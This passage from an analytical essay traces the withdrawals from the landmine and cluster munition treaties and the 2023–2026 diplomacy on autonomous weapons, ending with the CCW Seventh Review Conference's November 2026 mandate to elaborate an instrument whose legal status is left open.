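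Lithuania began to consider leaving the treaty after the American transfers started, according to Humanity & Inclusion's *Lithuania abandons cluster munition ban* (2024). The timing does not prove that the transfers were the cause, since the war itself was reason enough. If the transfers did contribute, a country outside the treaty changed a member's conduct, the reverse of what Docherty expected.

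The landmine treaty lost more members. On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended withdrawal because of the growing threat from Russia and Belarus (Liang, *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Ban Treaty*, 2025). Finland's prime minister followed in April. The five governments submitted their withdrawals between 27 June and 20 August 2025, and each took effect six months later (Arms Control Today, *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*). Poland was the last to leave, on 20 February 2026 (Global Rift, *The Ottawa Treaty at 29*, 2026).

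Ukraine's conduct is in some ways more damaging, because it broke the treaty while still a member. It has used antipersonnel mines since 2022 and received American ones in 2024, according to Human Rights Watch's *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty* (2025). A member at war cannot complete a withdrawal until the conflict ends, so Ukraine says it has "suspended" the treaty instead. Canada, the UN and legal experts say the treaty does not allow this. US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a new policy in December 2025 to allow wider American use of antipersonnel mines.

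Mines and other explosive remnants killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the highest total since 2020. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) links the toll to new use, production and acquisition of mines. The European withdrawals explain little of the toll, since the first took effect only at the end of December. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) attributes the rise to the wars in Myanmar and Syria.

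Most members have stayed in both treaties. The landmine treaty had 166 parties before the five left, and two of those, the Marshall Islands and Tonga, joined in 2025. The cluster munitions treaty had 111 after Lithuania left. But all the states that withdrew border Russia. States with little immediate need for the weapons have been the most likely to stay, so the totals are weaker evidence of the treaties' durability than they appear. If Russia refused to join a treaty on autonomous weapons, neighbours that joined would face the same problem, because they would be giving up weapons that Russia could still use. A CCW protocol would avoid this only if Russia agreed to be bound, and it has shown no sign of doing so.

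Goose does not seem to have commented publicly on the American transfers or the withdrawals, but his colleagues spoke for Human Rights Watch. Wareham, who was acting arms director when the transfers began, urged Lithuania's parliament not to leave and later said the five countries quitting the landmine treaty were putting their own civilians at risk. Hiznay argued in April 2025 that states had written the cluster munitions ban to apply in war as well as peace, and that it was unacceptable to abandon such rules because conflict had become more likely.

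He also offered some evidence that the stigma had survived. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Poland and several other European states showed little sign of having significant cluster munition stocks, although most had never accepted the ban. This fits Docherty's claim, but old weapons and tight budgets could also explain it. Hiznay was more troubled by the members that had kept quiet. Lithuania had privately told his organisation that it went ahead partly because some of its allies had expressed understanding in private. The five states planning to leave the landmine treaty reported similar messages from NATO allies, most of which belonged to both treaties.

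## Regional conferences, the General Assembly and the return to Geneva, 2023 to 2026

Between 2023 and 2026, the governments that wanted a treaty on autonomous weapons held several conferences of their own and repeatedly won votes in the UN General Assembly by wide margins, but they never opened negotiations outside the CCW. By September 2026, many of them and Human Rights Watch were again asking the CCW for a negotiating mandate.

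### The regional conferences

Latin American and Caribbean governments met in Belén, Costa Rica, in February 2023 and called for urgent negotiations on a legally binding instrument that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others. The Caribbean Community (CARICOM) made a similar declaration that September, and West African states did the same in Freetown, Sierra Leone, in April 2024. Later that month, Austria held a global conference in Vienna that drew 144 states, more than belonged to the CCW.

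These meetings brought in small countries that had played little part in the Geneva talks, including some that had never joined the CCW. But none of the meetings set a date or place for negotiations, and the Vienna conference ended with only a non-binding chair's summary. No government set a deadline for a treaty and led the effort to reach it, as Canada had for landmines and Norway for cluster munitions.

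### The General Assembly

The General Assembly normally votes twice on a disarmament resolution. Its First Committee, which includes every UN member, votes on the draft in the autumn, and the full Assembly votes some weeks later.

The full Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023, by 152 votes to 4 with 11 abstentions. It asked the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, to collect governments' views and report on them. Guterres had already called for a treaty by 2026 and repeated that deadline in his 2024 report, but only governments could start negotiations.

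In December 2024 the full Assembly adopted resolution 79/62 by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. This time it called for informal consultations, which 96 states attended in New York in May 2025. Countries outside the CCW could take part on the same terms as its members, but the consultations had no power to adopt a text or open negotiations.

The First Committee approved a third resolution in November 2025, by 156 votes to 5 with 8 abstentions, and the full Assembly adopted it the following month. The resolution urged the CCW's members to finish the text they were drafting in Geneva, with a view to future negotiations. The United States had supported the two earlier resolutions but voted against this one.

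On 29 October 2026 the First Committee went further and asked the CCW to start negotiating an instrument. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reports that 163 countries voted in favour and nine abstained. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against. They were outvoted, but all except North Korea belong to the CCW, and each of those four could block the negotiations in Geneva.

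The Assembly could have opened negotiations itself, as it had for nuclear weapons in 2016 with only 113 votes, but the sponsors of these resolutions never asked it to. Voting for a report or two days of consultations did not commit a government to negotiate without the main military powers, and the sponsors presumably kept their requests modest to keep the majority large.

Some governments that wanted a treaty also opposed changing the forum. At a preparatory meeting for the Seventh Review Conference in September 2026, South Africa asked for a clear negotiating mandate but warned against moving the talks outside the CCW, fearing that splitting the discussion between forums would deepen the divisions, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Singapore called a binding treaty the gold standard, but thought that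 one without the states most capable of building the weapons would hardly be effective. Such governments could help build a large majority in New York, but could not be counted on to support a treaty process outside the CCW.

### The draft text in Geneva

The CCW also had a draft, which the Assembly lacked. According to the United Nations, the parties had told the GGE in November 2023 to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The group could therefore work out what an agreement might contain while leaving open whether it would be legally binding. The group's chair explained in a briefing for the New York consultations, the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, that this was its first three-year mandate. The parties wanted the work done by the end of 2025 if possible, but the group took until the last day of its last session,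 in September 2026.

The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, introduced a draft in 2024 and kept revising it during the group's meetings, which took up 30 days in all. By September 2025, 42 states had said they were ready to negotiate from it. At the CCW's annual meeting that year, Brazil submitted a joint paper on behalf of states that wanted to move forward. Stop Killer Robots noted that the paper's supporters included both countries with a declared military interest in autonomous weapons and countries that the weapons might harm most. They had little chance to press the point at the meeting. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, it lasted 31 minutes and delegations skipped the general debate.

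Support kept growing. In August 2026 Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) reported that more than 70 states, including 66 CCW parties, were ready to negotiate from the draft, and that 130 countries favoured a binding treaty of some kind.

The same paper recommends a procedure in case consensus fails. Under Article 8 of the CCW, a majority of the parties can have a conference called to negotiate a proposed protocol. The CCW has 128 parties, so a majority is 65, and the 66 supporters were in principle already enough to bypass the objectors.

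The real number may be lower, because a government that is ready to negotiate from a text has not necessarily agreed to do so over American and Russian objections. The paper also does not explain how such a conference would adopt the finished protocol. The parties have always treated adoption as a matter for consensus, so opponents could attend and object at the end. Supporters could use the procedure to start negotiations, but they would still have to win the old argument about the consensus rule to complete them.

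### The elements agreed in September 2026

The GGE adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. In den Bosch called the result monumental when he presented it to the preparatory meeting a few days later. The group had agreed for the first time on a characterization of lethal autonomous weapons systems. It had also agreed that existing humanitarian law applies to them, that complying with it requires control and human judgement, and that states should take measures to reduce risks and preserve accountability.

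Several delegations regretted what the group had given up to reach this result. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been lost. Brazil said the group had removed the requirements, present in every earlier version, for the weapons to be reliable, predictable and traceable. Brazil also thought the group had weakened the prohibitions, leaving out the existing ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit. Cuba regretted the loss of the references to ethics. Germany would also have liked more, but thought the result excellent given the many ways the process could have failed.

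Human Rights Watch had asked for most of this language to stay. On 1 September Docherty, who had written its 2022 case for leaving the CCW, urged the GGE to adopt the draft as it stood or in a stronger form. She warned that anything less would undo twelve years of progress, in a statement given in full in Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026). She wanted further changes, including a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, but said those could wait for negotiations.

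The group then adopted a weaker text. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), published on 7 September, Human Rights Watch still judged the text a sufficient foundation for negotiations and asked the November Review Conference for a mandate to begin them. Four years earlier, the organisation had advised states to stop waiting for such a mandate.

This was probably more a change of tactics than of opinion. The CCW had a text and a majority of members willing to negotiate from it, and no outside process had either. Stop Killer Robots wrote in its August paper that the procedure or forum mattered less than getting negotiations started, and that if some states refused to take part, the others should go ahead without them.

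The September agreement also strengthened the case of the CCW's defenders, because Russia joined a consensus on substance after years of obstructing even modest results. But the parties reached that consensus partly by deleting what a few of them disliked, much as Human Rights Watch had predicted. The agreement is good evidence that the CCW can produce a text, but weaker evidence that the text would be strict.

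### The positions before the Review Conference

The GGE left the next step to the Review Conference and recommended only that the parties endorse the elements and decide by consensus how the group should continue.

At the preparatory meeting, Russia called the CCW the best possible platform and said that discussing the subject elsewhere would be counterproductive. It wanted the GGE to remain a forum for discussion and saw no convincing reason for new restrictions. It thought each state should decide for itself how humans would control the weapons.

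The United States was more accommodating about the work, though not about the treaty. It praised the agreed characterization and the paragraphs on human judgement, and proposed a mandate lasting several years, with more meeting time and subgroups for legal and technical questions. It also wanted states to exchange information voluntarily on how they apply the law. The American delegate spoke of developing "an instrument" but did not say that it should be binding. Løvold reports that both countries preferred voluntary guidelines to a protocol.

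India wanted more time to deliberate and opposed any parallel set of rules. France could accept a negotiating mandate but would settle for whatever commanded consensus. Brazil would not accept a simple renewal of the old mandate. Panama asked the parties to explore Article 8 and suggested cutting the meetings to five days at most if they did renew the mandate.

In October, seven countries proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027, with a draft protocol due the same year. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) lists them as Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, who was to chair the committee handling the subject, circulated a slower version on 23 October. His draft mandate kept the negotiations and the protocol but allowed 15 days in 2027 and 15 in 2028. Closed consultations on it began five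 days later.

Campaigners thought even this was too slow. Stop Killer Robots wanted negotiations to last no more than a year. It said, in a passage Løvold quotes, that a mandate for anything less than a protocol, or for no specified outcome, would be "a meaningless waste of resources that states should reject". Løvold, whose newsletter belongs to the advocacy group Lex International, described the fate of Schialer's draft as a test of the CCW's credibility. Belgium, a party to the convention, similarly warned that failure to adopt a treaty mandate would significantly weaken confidence in it.

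### The conference, 16 to 21 November 2026

The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November under the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni. A treaty had more supporters there than at any previous CCW meeting. Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. If nearly all of those states were parties to the CCW, they made up more than two-thirds of its membership, compared with a little over half in 2021.

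Outside pressure was also stronger. The ICRC had said in an advocacy paper, *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*, that the weapons were already a reality and spreading fast. On 18 November it issued another appeal, *Autonomous weapons* (2026), warning states to act now to preserve meaningful human control. How widely the weapons were being used was less clear. Activists told the Associated Press that armed drones able to strike on their own had appeared in some conflicts, but there had been no widespread rollout.

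The talks ran past their Friday deadline into the early hours of Saturday 21 November. As in 2021, the dispute was over a verb. Thöni told AFP that some countries had objected to "negotiate" and that the parties had settled on "elaborate", according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). He said the parties had agreed "to launch the elaboration of an international instrument" over the next two years. A Swiss news report reproduced in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026) names the United States among the opponents of a specific negotiating mandate. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the agreement also left open whether future measures would be legally binding.

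| Mandate or proposal | Task | Intended result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted in 2021 | Consider proposals and elaborate | Possible measures | 10 days in 2022 |
| Adopted in 2023 | Consider and formulate | Elements of an instrument, nature left open | 30 days, 2024 to 2026 |
| Seven countries, October 2026 | Negotiate | Draft protocol | 25 days in 2027 |
| Peru's draft, October 2026 | Negotiate | Draft protocol | 30 days, 2027 and 2028 |
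| Adopted in November 2026 | Elaborate | An instrument, legal status left open | Two years, to 2028 |

The new mandate is an advance on the one from 2021. That year the parties dropped both "negotiate" and "instrument" from the wording, and in 2026 they restored only "instrument". They now have to produce some kind of agreement, whereas before they only had to consider measures or list elements.

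The lost verb may matter less than the mandate's failure to specify the instrument's legal status. In UN usage "elaborate" can mean drafting a treaty, and the General Assembly used the word in 2019 when it set up the committee that wrote the UN convention on cybercrime. But that committee's instructions specified a convention, while the CCW's new mandate refers only to an instrument, which could be a protocol or a set of voluntary guidelines. The parties have postponed that choice, and when they make it, one objection will again be enough to block a protocol.

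### How governments and campaigners read the result

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement". She conceded that the glass might be half full or half empty, because Guterres had hoped for a binding deal in 2026. That deadline has been missed, and he leaves office at the end of the year. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador had presided, described the result as a mandate to begin drafting and "a significant step forward". Thöni expected the work to settle which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which it allows with regulation.

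The Red Cross had set a higher standard before the conference, calling it a key opportunity to launch negotiations on a new protocol. The parties did not clearly launch those negotiations. They may eventually write a protocol, but nothing they agreed to commits them to one.

Campaigners were much harsher. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down" and said it did not set out a clear path to a binding instrument. Beatrice Fihn, who founded Lex International, accused states of putting the problem off for two more years. Max Tegmark, the founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a treaty, said governments had decided it was enough to keep talking. This slightly understates the result, because the parties now have an agreed text and an instruction to turn it into an agreement. But the countries that resisted binding rules in 2021 were still resisting them, and they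 gave up very little by accepting two more years of drafting.

Verity Coyle is deputy director for arms at Human Rights Watch, which published *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). She afterwards called the outcome "disappointing" and said it did not provide the urgent action needed while the technology was racing ahead. Goose had told countries in his 2021 statement to pursue a different avenue. Coyle did not mention one in the remarks AFP quoted.

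A party can still propose a protocol under Article 8 at any time, but the new mandate has probably made a majority harder to assemble. A government that would rather not confront Washington and Moscow can now say that drafting is already under way and that it wants to wait for the result in 2028.
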